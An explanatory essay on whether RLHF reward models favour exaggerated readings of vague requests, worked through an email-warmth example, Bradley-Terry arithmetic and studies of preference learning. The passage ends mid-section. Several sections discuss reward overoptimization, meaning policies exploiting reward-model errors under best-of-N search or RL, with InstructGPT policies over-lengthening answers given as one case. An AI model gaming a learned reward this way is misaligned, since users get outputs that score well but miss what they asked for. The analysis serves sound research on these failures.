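# Do reward models favour exaggerated readings of vague requests?

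## What it would mean for a reward model to over-read a request

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's output for a given request. Developers train it on records of which outputs people chose, so that a higher score means people are more likely to choose that output. They then use the scores to train chatbots and image generators, or to pick the best of several outputs. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's fame to the release of ChatGPT.

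Many requests to these systems are vague, meaning they leave open how much of some quality the person wants or which of several things the person means. A reward model over-reads such a request when it gives a higher score to an output that goes too far in the requested direction than to one that matches what the person wanted.

Someone who has drafted an email to a colleague might ask a chatbot to "make this email a bit friendlier". The chatbot could add one warm word or a lot of praise. The table lists some possible versions, each with a made-up warmth score from 0 to 10. The two coldest versions are for a later example, in which the request is to make the email less friendly.

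| Warmth | Version |
|---|---|
| 0 | March figures by Friday. |
| 2 | Sam, please send me the March figures by Friday. |
| 3 (the draft) | Hi Sam, please send me the March figures by Friday. |
| 4 | Hi Sam, please send me the March figures by Friday. Thanks! |
| 5 | Hi Sam, hope your week is going well. Could you send me the March figures by Friday? Thanks! |
| 6 | Hi Sam, hope your week is going well. Could you send me the March figures by Friday? You always do such a careful job on them. Thanks! |
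| 9 | Dearest Sam!! You are an absolute star and we are all so lucky to have you! Whenever you get a moment before Friday, I would be endlessly grateful for those wonderful March figures! |

If the person wanted the version at 5 but a reward model scores the version at 9 highest, something has gone wrong, and there is more than one possible explanation.

### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference data, which record which of two or more outputs to the same request a person chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors, called labelers, ranked between four and nine outputs for each request. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The labelers had to infer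 what the writer of the request wanted, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. They had only the text to go on, and the paper acknowledges that they could misread the user's intention. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), states that the procedure fits the model's behaviour to the preferences of the labelers and of the researchers who guide them.

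Some of what labelers think never reaches the reward model. Interfaces often let them mark how much better one output is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly kept only which output won for training. Lambert also stresses that a "chosen" output is only better than the alternatives shown. Suppose a labeler compares the untouched draft (warmth 3) with the gushing version (warmth 9), and picks the gushing one because it at least does something. The data then show that 9 beat 3, but not how a version with warmth 5 would have compared with either.

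To turn choices into scores, developers usually take a language model, swap its final layer for one that puts out a single number, and fit the result with a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the request, A and B are two outputs, and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by lowering the loss −log sigmoid(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)) for each pair.

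*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports the scores that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave to two answers about what mitochondria do in a cell. A short, correct answer got 1.23 and a longer, wrong one got −0.92. The difference is 2.15, and sigmoid(2.15) is about 0.90, so the predicted chance that a person would choose the short answer is about 90%. If a labeler chose the short answer, the loss would be about 0.11 and training would hardly change the network, but if the labeler chose the long one, the loss would be about 2.26 and training would push hard to close or reverse the gap.

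Huo and colleagues also use the pair to point out that one can't tell from the scores whether the short answer won because it was correct or because it was short. The emails raise the same problem. If the gushing version scored 1.23 and the version at warmth 5 scored −0.92, the formula would again give 90%, but one couldn't tell from the two scores whether the request had affected the result.

Only differences in score matter. Adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged, and the constant can vary between requests because the two outputs in a training pair always answer the same request. A score of 1.23 means nothing by itself, and comparing it with a score for another request means little. The order of the outputs to a single request does carry meaning, especially which one scores highest.

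The highest-scoring output also matters most when a reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, a system writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In training, the policy (the model that writes the replies) produces a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty when InstructGPT drifted too far from its starting point, which slows the policy's movement towards the highest-scoring reply but doesn't change which reply that is. Much the same is true of images. Most popular image generators show several images per prompt, and Lambert describes companies using records of which image the user picked to train their models further.

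### What "a bit friendlier" leaves open

The email request is vague about degree. People attach rough sizes to words like "a bit", but a language model may not use the same ones. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a 1959 study by Cliff in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" could behave as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that architects should spend more time on innovation, put one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" before "more", and had the model set the share of time as a number. With randomness turned off, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50%, while "drastically" produced 70%. "Moderately" produced 45%, less than "slightly". When the instruction also gave the current share, that figure explained far more of the answer than the word did.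 When the current share was 75%, the median answer was 80% for all ten words.

Tabach's experiment concerns a model acting on instructions, not a reward model scoring the results, so it is not evidence that reward models over-read requests. It does show that a degree word may not always mean the same amount of change. For example, "a bit friendlier" means something different when the draft is already warm.

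Other requests are vague about meaning. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, count a question as ambiguous if it has distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. One of their examples is a request to a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, show GPT-4 and Gemini answering a question about "football" as though the word had a single meaning. They suspect that the preference data causes this behaviour. Labelers usually judge one reply at a time, without seeing the rest of the conversation, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better to them than a question that would have clarified the request.

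A reward model can over-read a request when one reading goes further than another. Making an email "friendlier" might mean softening the tone of two sentences or, going further, rewriting the whole email as if to an old friend. Over-reading doesn't arise with "football", because neither meaning of the word is an exaggeration of the other.

In both kinds of case, the standard is the intended reading, which is what the requester wanted, as they would state or choose it themselves. A labeler's guess or a researcher's idea of good taste is not a substitute for it. When a request is vague about degree, the intended reading is a level of intensity, meaning how strongly an output shows a quality such as warmth, length, drama or colour.

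A person's ideal point is the level they like best. The idea comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, and *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models. Each person has a point in the space of possible outputs and tends to choose whichever output is nearer to it. The bigger the difference between the two squared distances, the more reliable the choice. If the ideal point is 5, the version at 4 is one step away and the version at 9 is four steps away, so the person will nearly always choose the one at 4, with the single added "Thanks!". The untouched draft, two steps away, should also beat the gushing version, so overdoing a change can be worse than making none.

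The Bradley-Terry formula allows for such a peak. It only turns differences in score into probabilities, so the network can give its highest score to a moderate level of warmth. Chen and colleagues point out that one can reinterpret the usual set-up as an ideal point model, where differences in score represent differences in distance from the ideal point. In one version of their model, the ideal point depends on the request. The email example needs this, since "friendlier" should move the peak up and "less friendly" should move it down. Whether training on comparisons puts the peak in the right place is a separate question.

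### Three reasons the gushing email might score highest

Overshoot is the intensity that the reward model scores highest minus the intensity the user wanted. In the example, it is 9 − 5 = +4. At least three things could produce an apparent overshoot of that size.

A reward model that over-reads a request favours replies that move in the requested direction but go too far. The user wanted friendliness to rise from 3 to 5, and the reward model gives its highest score to a reply at 9. A reward model with a fixed taste scores some quality highly whatever the request says. If that quality is warmth, it adds credit for warm words to every reply, so its highest score goes to a reply that is too warm even when nobody has mentioned friendliness. A third possibility is that users share the reward model's preference, since they may well write "a bit" out of politeness. If the people who ask for "a bit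 friendlier" pick the gushing version when they see all the candidates, then they wanted a 9 and the reward model has made no error.

Comparing the scores with users' own choices reveals a shared preference, but it doesn't distinguish over-reading from a fixed taste, because either can make the scores peak at 9 when the user wanted 5. A request for less does distinguish them. Suppose the same person, with the same draft, now writes "make this email a bit less friendly" and wants the version at 2.

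| What the reward model does | Peak for "a bit friendlier" (user wants 5) | Peak for "a bit less friendly" (user wants 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reads: triples the step the user wanted | 9 (overshoot +4) | 0 (overshoot −2) |
| Has a fixed taste: adds 4 to the warmth the user wanted | 9 (overshoot +4) | 6 (overshoot +4) |
| Does both: doubles the step, then adds 2 | 9 (overshoot +4) | 3 (overshoot +1) |

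If a reward model over-reads requests, the direction of its error depends on the request. When the user asks for a cooler draft, the curt "March figures by Friday" scores highest, although it is too cold. If the model instead has a fixed taste for warmth, it errs towards warmth whatever the request, and the highest-scoring reply is even warmer than the draft the user wanted cooled down.

The mixed case is awkward, and I see no reason to think it is rare. The reward model is doubling every step, but because the untouched draft scores highest when the user asks for less warmth, it looks as if the model only has a mild preference for warmth. A test that used only the sign would miss the over-reading. The test also has to use the sizes, which requires a measure of warmth with even steps, and that is much harder to get than it looks from the table.

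Users also disagree more often than the single score suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several labelers had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples. Labelers split over length in 38% to 44% of the disagreements the researchers analysed, and over an underspecified task in 20% to 22%. Most of the disagreements came from differing tastes, not mistakes. Yet even on pairs that most labelers had called a tie, one leading reward model gave the reply it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral "human preference", since the resulting score also depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model. If half of all users want the email at 4 and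 half want it at 9, a peak at 9 overshoots by five for the first half and is exactly right for the second. Anyone reporting a figure for overshoot therefore has to say whose wishes it is measured against.

A high score for one gushing email is weak evidence of over-reading, because reward models make many errors. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose judgments they weren't trained on about 70% of the time, on a task where labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Over-reading is systematic only if reward models consistently err by going too far in the direction the user asked for. This has to happen in reward models from different developers, for warmth as well as length or colour, and for requests for less as well as requests for more. A reward model that goes too far on length but not far enough on warmth is inaccurate without systematically over-reading,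 and its average overshoot could be close to zero.

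## The argument that comparison training rewards too much

If most of the outputs that labelers compare are milder than the user wanted, labelers will usually choose the more intense one, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn that more intense outputs are always better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes this argument about length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point. According to a footnote, this was a real problem in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where trained policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

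### The arithmetic of overshoot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "write Sam a friendly reminder about the March figures" and wants a warmth of 4 on the earlier scale, which is the version that ends with "Thanks!". A simple formula for the user's satisfaction with a reply of warmth a is

u(a) = −(k/2)(a − t)²

Here t is the user's ideal point, and k sets how quickly satisfaction falls on either side of it. Subtracting one reply's satisfaction from another's gives

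u(a₁) − u(a₂) = k(a₁ − a₂)(t − (a₁ + a₂)/2)

The last bracket is the distance from the midpoint of the two replies up to the ideal point, t. Whenever the midpoint is below t, the user prefers the warmer reply, even if that reply is too warm. For example, the user prefers a reply at 5 to a reply at 2 because their midpoint, 3.5, is below t.

Suppose k = 0.2, t = 4, and labelers share the user's taste and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The developer has only replies at warmth 2 and 3 to show them. The difference in satisfaction is 0.2 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.3, so they choose the warmer reply about 57% of the time. If the reward model is linear in warmth, r(a) = wa, the best fit is w = 0.3.

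That line predicts the choices in the training data perfectly. But it scores a reply at 8 above a reply at 4 by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it predicts that people would choose the reply at 8 about 77% of the time. The user's satisfaction actually falls by 1.6 between 4 and 8, so the true figure is about 17%. The line gives the highest score on the scale to a reply at 10, an overshoot of 6.

If all the training pairs are of one kind, the fitted slope is k times the distance from the pair's midpoint to t. Colder training replies therefore make the slope steeper, so the developer with the coldest chatbot would have the reward model that favours gushing most strongly. For example, pairs at 0 and 1 would give a slope of 0.7.

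The same thing can happen when a user wants less warmth. Suppose a user asks for "a brisk reminder" and wants a warmth of 2, and the training replies are at 3 and 4. The colder reply is preferred 57% of the time, the slope is −0.3, and "March figures by Friday" gets the highest score. To over-read both kinds of request, the network must learn a different slope for each. If it learns only one, the two slopes cancel when the requests are equally common. If requests for friendliness are more common, a positive slope remains and applies to every request, which is a fixed preference for warmth rather than over-reading.

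### When the training data include replies that are too warm

The algebra applies equally to too much and too little. In the table, the user's ideal is always 4, and only the replies that the labelers compare vary.

| Pairs in the training data | Warmer reply wins | Fitted slope | Warmth with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2 and 3 | 57% | +0.30 | 10 |
| Three quarters at 2 and 3, one quarter at 5 and 6 | 54% | +0.15 | 10 |
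| Half at 2 and 3, half at 5 and 6 | 50% | 0 | All equal |
| All at 5 and 6 | 43% | −0.30 | 0 |

If the training replies are all too warm, the reward model instead gives its highest score to the coldest reply. Mixing some replies that are too warm into a set that is otherwise too cold halves the slope, but the warmest reply still scores highest because a straight line can only peak at one end.

A reward model does better if its score can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose the score is r(a) = ba − ca². The pairs comparing 2 with 3 require b − 5c = 0.3, and the pairs comparing 5 with 6 require b − 11c = −0.3. These give b = 0.8 and c = 0.1, so the score peaks at exactly 4.

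In principle, even data from one side of the ideal point could reveal the peak. The warmer reply wins 62% of the time in pairs at 1 and 2 but only 57% in pairs at 2 and 3, and someone who knew that the curve was a parabola could calculate where its advantage would disappear. The difference is hard to detect in practice, though, because it takes about 830 comparisons of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

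Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result that explains the table. Of the reward functions the model can represent, Bradley-Terry training picks the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can represent the true preferences, training is guaranteed to recover them only for pairs in the data. If the data never compare 8 with 4, that pair has no weight. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* likewise warns that a low training loss guarantees a good reward only where the training data have high coverage.

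Two faults can therefore lead to the same overshoot. The straight line can't represent a peak. A large network can, but its training data may not show where the peak is. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* calls the first fault model misspecification and the second reward misgeneralization. Real reward models are large networks, so misgeneralization is the more plausible problem, and it depends on how networks behave outside the range of their training data.

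In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that, under idealised training conditions, the predictions of a two-layer network of this kind approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions became almost straight as soon as the inputs left the training range, and the networks failed to continue quadratic curves. In the email example, a network that had learned the user's curve perfectly up to a warmth of 3 would have a slope of 0.2 there. If it continued in a straight line, its score for a warmth of 8 would be 0.8 higher than its score for a warmth of 4.

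Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found similar behaviour with GELU, a smoother unit that is common in modern language models. They trained a network on x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000, it returned about 1,100. The training range included the bottom of the parabola, so the network's output rose on both sides as it should, but far too slowly. A similar mistake would be fairly harmless in a reward model. If its data covered both sides of the ideal level of warmth, it could keep lowering its score as replies got warmer, and it would matter little that the score fell too slowly.

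There is also evidence against the runaway line. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards a constant output as the inputs get less familiar. Rocha and colleagues limit their own claim to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that keep internal values within bounds). Reward models usually have normalisation layers because they are built from language models. A reward model might therefore give similar scores to a very warm reply and an absurdly warm one. That would be a milder fault than rewarding each extra compliment, but it still wouldn't discourage gushing.

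Developers can also collect new comparisons after the chatbot has changed. Suppose the reward model has pushed it to write replies with warmth 7 and 8. Labelers who compare them will choose the warmer one only 33% of the time, so a reward model whose scores can rise and then fall with warmth will learn to score the 8 below the 7. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* recommends fresh feedback for this reason. Under some simplifying assumptions, its formula predicts that splitting the same amount of training into more rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final quality in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

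So the argument depends on whether replies to vague requests in the training data mostly do too little, which the theory can't establish. They may show too little of one quality but not of another. Replies from a chatbot that already gushes would produce comparisons like those in the table's last row, and a reward model trained on them would err towards coldness.

### When one output always wins

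The slope of 0.3 is small because labelers disagree, choosing the cooler reply 43% of the time. Suppose instead that every labeler picks the warmer reply whenever a request contains the word "friendly". The Bradley-Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 100% only when the gap in scores is infinite, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3, and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

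*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this undermines the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two replies by e^(gap/τ). Suppose τ = 1 and a chatbot starts with one reply at warmth 8 for every hundred at warmth 4. A gap of 1.2 raises this to about three for every hundred. With a gap of 12, the chatbot writes about 1,600 replies at warmth 8 for each one at warmth 4. If the gap is infinite, the losing reply disappears however strong the penalty is.

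This can happen even when preferences aren't unanimous, because a small sample can make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer a reply, three labelers will all choose it about half the time. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, note that in open datasets each pair usually appears only once, with a yes-or-no label. A pair on which 57% of people agree can therefore get the same label as one on which 99% agree. They calculate that estimating an even split to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 labels.

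A rarely compared output can also get the highest score by luck. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three options, where option 1 has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. The data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison, and if it wins, the best fit gives it a reward infinitely higher than option 1's. A gushing email that appeared once and happened to win could be overrated in the same way, at least if the reward model learned a separate score for each email. A network trained on many similar emails is less exposed to a single odd result. Zhu and colleagues move each label towards the model's own predicted probability during training, so that a pair with few comparisons has little influence.

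Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that, in practice, developers regularise reward models and end up underfitting them, which keeps the gaps between scores finite and the penalty effective. They are more worried about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and so loses this protection.

Large gaps also don't determine which reply scores highest. If a reply at 4 beat every other reply every time, the gaps would be huge, but the reward model would still score the best reply highest. One-sided preferences mostly amplify whatever direction the reward model has already learned. If it has learned "more is better", they make over-reading worse, but they don't cause it except in cases like the lucky single win.

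Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the policy to maximise a reply's probability of winning a comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, standard training in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, so raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Under IPO, the first increase is worth only 0.009 and the second is worth 0.4. This keeps the penalty effective, but it can't supply comparisons that labelers never made. With data only at 2 and 3, IPO has no more information about a reply at 8 than the straight line had.

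### Treating a casual choice as a deliberate signal

A learner can also infer too much from people's choices by assuming that they choose more deliberately than they do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who does what works, from a pedagogic person, who acts to teach an observer what they want. A robot can assume either when it interprets someone's behaviour.

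In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The person stays on the pavement. A literal person would do this half the time even if the grass were allowed, so a robot that was undecided should put the chance that the grass is off limits at two thirds. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that assumes the person is teaching it therefore becomes certain that the grass is off limits, and if the person was only walking to the goal, the robot has inferred far too much.

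Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person, in any game where the two share a payoff. A literal robot is already the best possible response to a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't improve on it. Replacing the literal person with a pedagogic one can't lower the payoff, because the pedagogic person by definition acts at least as helpfully towards the literal robot.

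They then tested the robots on data from 60 people moving through small grid worlds, where tiles of each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some had been told that a learner would see their route. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot had no advantage even with people who were trying to teach, and only 70% of those people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one.

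A user may add "friendly" to a request out of habit, and a labeler may pick the warmer of two emails with only a slight preference for it. By analogy, a learner that treated either choice as a deliberate lesson would put a lot of weight on warmth.

One weakness of the analogy is that Milli and Dragan studied demonstrations, and the Bradley-Terry formula is itself literal in their sense. It assumes that labelers pick the output they like better, with some noise, rather than picking in order to teach. If reward models do make pedagogic inferences, these probably come from the underlying language model, which may have learned from ordinary text that people mention friendliness when they want a lot of it. This is a guess that the grid-world data can't test.

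*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in simulations and a user study, that assuming people choose more rationally than they do could badly damage the learned reward. But in a plain Bradley-Terry fit, a single rationality setting for all the data only scales the scores up or down, so it can't move the peak from 4 to 8.

### Models with an ideal point built in

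The user in the email example fits Coombs's one-dimensional ideal point model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that psychometricians and political scientists have long used such models for people whose preferences differ. An obvious response to the overshoot argument is to build the ideal point into the reward model, so that it can't learn a reward that rises indefinitely along that dimension.

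The PAL framework offers two ways to do this. In one, the network turns the request and output into a point in a learned space and scores it by its distance from a fixed ideal point. In the other, the request determines the ideal point, and the score depends on the angle between the ideal point and the output. The cosine of an angle can't exceed 1, so this score has a ceiling. A ceiling doesn't guarantee a peak at moderate warmth, because the network learns the space as well as the ideal point and could place warmer emails ever closer to the ideal.

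Building in an ideal point seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images. The version in which the request sets the ideal point predicted 71.1% of the choices, and PickScore, a conventional reward model that takes far more computing power to train, predicted 71.9%. When they added colour filters to create two groups of users with different tastes, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a reward model that treated all users alike. Neither test shows whether a model's score peaks at the intensity people want, because both measure only how often the model picks the image people preferred from a pair.

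PAL represents each user as a weighted average of a few typical users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that this fails for anyone whose ideal point lies outside the typical users' range. For instance, if the mildest typical user wants a warmth of 4, no average can represent someone who wants a 2.

The choice of training pairs matters as much for an ideal point model as it did for the straight line. Suppose a developer fits the model to the original comparisons between warmth levels 2 and 3, where the warmer reply won 57% of the time. An ideal point of 4 with k = 0.2, 3 with k = 0.6, or 8.5 with k = 0.05 would fit these data exactly. To distinguish a user who wants a polite "Thanks!" from one who wants to gush, the developer needs comparisons at other levels of warmth, preferably including some replies that are too warm.

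## Three competing explanations: fixed tastes, many readings, and search

A reward model could give a gushing email the highest score even if its training data included plenty of replies that were too warm. It might score warmth highly whatever the request. It might average the preferences of users who want different things. Or its scores might be accurate for nearly every reply a chatbot writes but badly wrong for a few unusual ones, which appear only when a system searches for the highest score.

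### A taste that ignores the request

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) state the fixed-taste account most clearly, in *Position*. They write about image generators, which developers train both to follow instructions and to make pictures that people generally like. These aims conflict when someone wants a blurred, badly lit or unhappy picture, perhaps as satire. Guo and colleagues argue that the generators then favour general appeal over the instructions, and their experiments on image reward models support this. They attribute this to design rather than technical failure, because developers built the models to please "an imaginary, abstract person" with everyone's average taste.

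They also explain how such a taste gets into the data. The developers of HPSv3, an image reward model, accepted only annotators whose judgments matched those of professional artists 80% of the time, then trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. Anyone who would pick the grainy photograph tends to disagree with the rest, so these filters remove most of the evidence that some people want grain and leave mostly evidence of what nearly everyone likes. Krea, an image-generation company, reported similar leanings in LAION Aesthetics, a scorer that developers often use to choose training images. It favoured pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, according to Krea's report as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025).

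A small change to the earlier formula turns this into a prediction. Suppose the score for an email is the user's satisfaction plus a bonus v for every step of warmth:

r(a) = −(k/2)(a − t)² + va

This peaks at a = t + v/k, so the overshoot is v/k whatever the user's ideal point t is. With k = 0.2 and v = 0.8, the overshoot is a constant 4, as in the first section's example.

The formula also covers more specific requests. If precise wording makes the score fall more steeply on either side of t, k rises. At k = 0.8 the overshoot is only 1, but it is still towards warmth. Guo and colleagues go further and complain that a taste can override even an explicit instruction. In the formula, that would mean k rises too little or v is very large.

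They accept the objection that pleasing the majority is a sensible default, but say a system must still carry out an unusual request when the user spells it out. They add that this needn't make ordinary pictures worse, since Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image do well at both ordinary and unusual requests. This reply is strongest for explicit requests. If someone asks only for "a portrait", the version most people like is a reasonable guess, and it doesn't go against anything the user said. "A bit less friendly" is vague about the amount but clear about the direction, so a reward model that favours a warmer email is wrong on any view.

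Guo and colleagues also worry that users adapt to what the generators give them, which they call "reversed alignment". If they are right, any test that compares scores with users' own choices is harder to interpret. Users who had grown used to gushing emails would choose them more often, so the reward model's scores would appear to match their preferences.

### Many users, one score

A reward model has no information about who made a request. One request Zhang and colleagues examined was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply, written in character, described the server as robust and scalable. The other contained only a command prompt. Both were valid readings of the request, and labelers disagreed about which was better.

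The same thing can happen with degree. Suppose many people ask a chatbot to "write Sam a friendly reminder about the March figures", and 80% of them want a warmth of 3 while 20% want an 8. Using the earlier formula for each person's satisfaction, the average is

−(k/2)[0.8(a − 3)² + 0.2(a − 8)²]

which peaks at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. A reward model that learned this average perfectly would give its highest score to an email one step warmer than most people want, though nobody had misread anything.

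The 20% would find the same email four steps too cold. The average overshoot across all users is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A researcher would therefore find exaggeration by asking a typical user, but none by averaging over all users.

If the proportions were reversed, the peak would be at 7 and most people would get less warmth than they wanted. The account predicts exaggeration only where the less common wishes are the more extreme ones. That seems plausible for many vague requests. Few people who ask for a friendlier email want one that is only slightly warmer, so there is little room below the common wish and a lot of room above it. But averaging can't make the score keep rising with warmth. Everyone in the example prefers an 8 to a 10, so a reward model that scored a 10 highest would have some other fault.

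Krea's team describe one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. They say that training on both users' choices gives a blend that isn't "biased enough to make either party happy". This is an argument for separate models, but it also suggests that pooling preferences usually makes outputs bland.

#### What the pooled choices actually teach

The figure of 4 is only approximate, because reward models are trained on choices rather than direct measurements of satisfaction. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks replies by Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of beating another reply from the pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each reply's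 predicted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate, or changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data and a network that can give each reply any score.

In the 80/20 example, suppose the pool has one email at each whole level of warmth from 0 to 10, and people choose with Bradley-Terry noise at k = 0.2. The Borda count then peaks at a warmth of about 3.8, close to the average. If everyone instead always picks the email nearer their ideal, the count peaks at 3 and the exaggeration disappears.

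The noise in people's choices reflects how much they care. Those who want a 3 only slightly prefer it to a 4, so they pick the 4 about 48% of the time. Those who want an 8 prefer the 4 more strongly and pick it about 71% of the time. Together they choose the 4 in 52% of comparisons. Without noise, they would choose the 3 in 80%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that noiseless votes don't show how strong a preference is. Repeated noisy choices from one person would eventually show this, but preference data mix choices from many people without identifying who made each one, and each person may have made only one comparison.

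Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from pooled comparisons alone. They also show that the Borda count tends to give too little weight to strong feelings. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grants care strongly about seeing them mentioned, but the chatbot learns to mention them less. If the people who want gushing emails are a passionate minority, the same effect would keep the peak closer to what the majority wants.

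Developers often go further and reduce several labelers' choices on each pair to a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. If people choose consistently, the email at 3 wins every contest and the votes of the other 20% have no effect on the result. The many-readings explanation can therefore account for some exaggeration, but common ways of preparing the data weaken it.

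Real reward models don't average very faithfully either. Zhang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence they had found about ties by training a Bradley-Terry model on every label instead of the majority vote, which lowered the favoured reply's predicted chance of winning from 66% to 58%. But the model was still about as decisive on pairs that divided the labelers as on pairs where they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a spread of opinions for each reply, as do Siththaranjan and colleagues. Such a model could flag the friendly reminder as a request on which people differ, but it is less clear what to do next. Siththaranjan and colleagues improve resistance to harmful requests by scoring each reply at the low end of its predicted spread. But in the 80/20 example, a rule that protects the least satisfied group would pick 5.5, halfway between the two ideals, and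 most users would get an even warmer email than before.

### Errors that only a search turns up

On the search account, the scores are roughly right for ordinary outputs, and exaggeration appears when a policy or selection procedure searches for the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. A generator produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third only 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but scores the third highest because of an irrelevant feature.

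Best-of-N sampling picks the third output whenever it is among the N samples, even though someone who checked this reward model on a few typical outputs would probably think well of it. With the example's numbers, this rule gives the following results.

| Outputs sampled | Chance that the bad output wins | Average acceptability of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
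| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |

A little search helps because it picks the best ordinary output, but more search does harm because it keeps finding the rare output that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. If that output is a gushing email, one isolated error in the reward model could make a chatbot look as though it had learned to exaggerate.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much the winner's score overstates its quality. If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, the average overstatement is at most √(2 log K), where K is the number of candidates. This limit grows slowly but never levels off, from about 1.7 for 4 candidates to 2.9 for 64 and 4.3 for 10,000.

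#### Reward models that agree until a policy moves

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found early support for this account. They trained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source as the training data. For the largest model size on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

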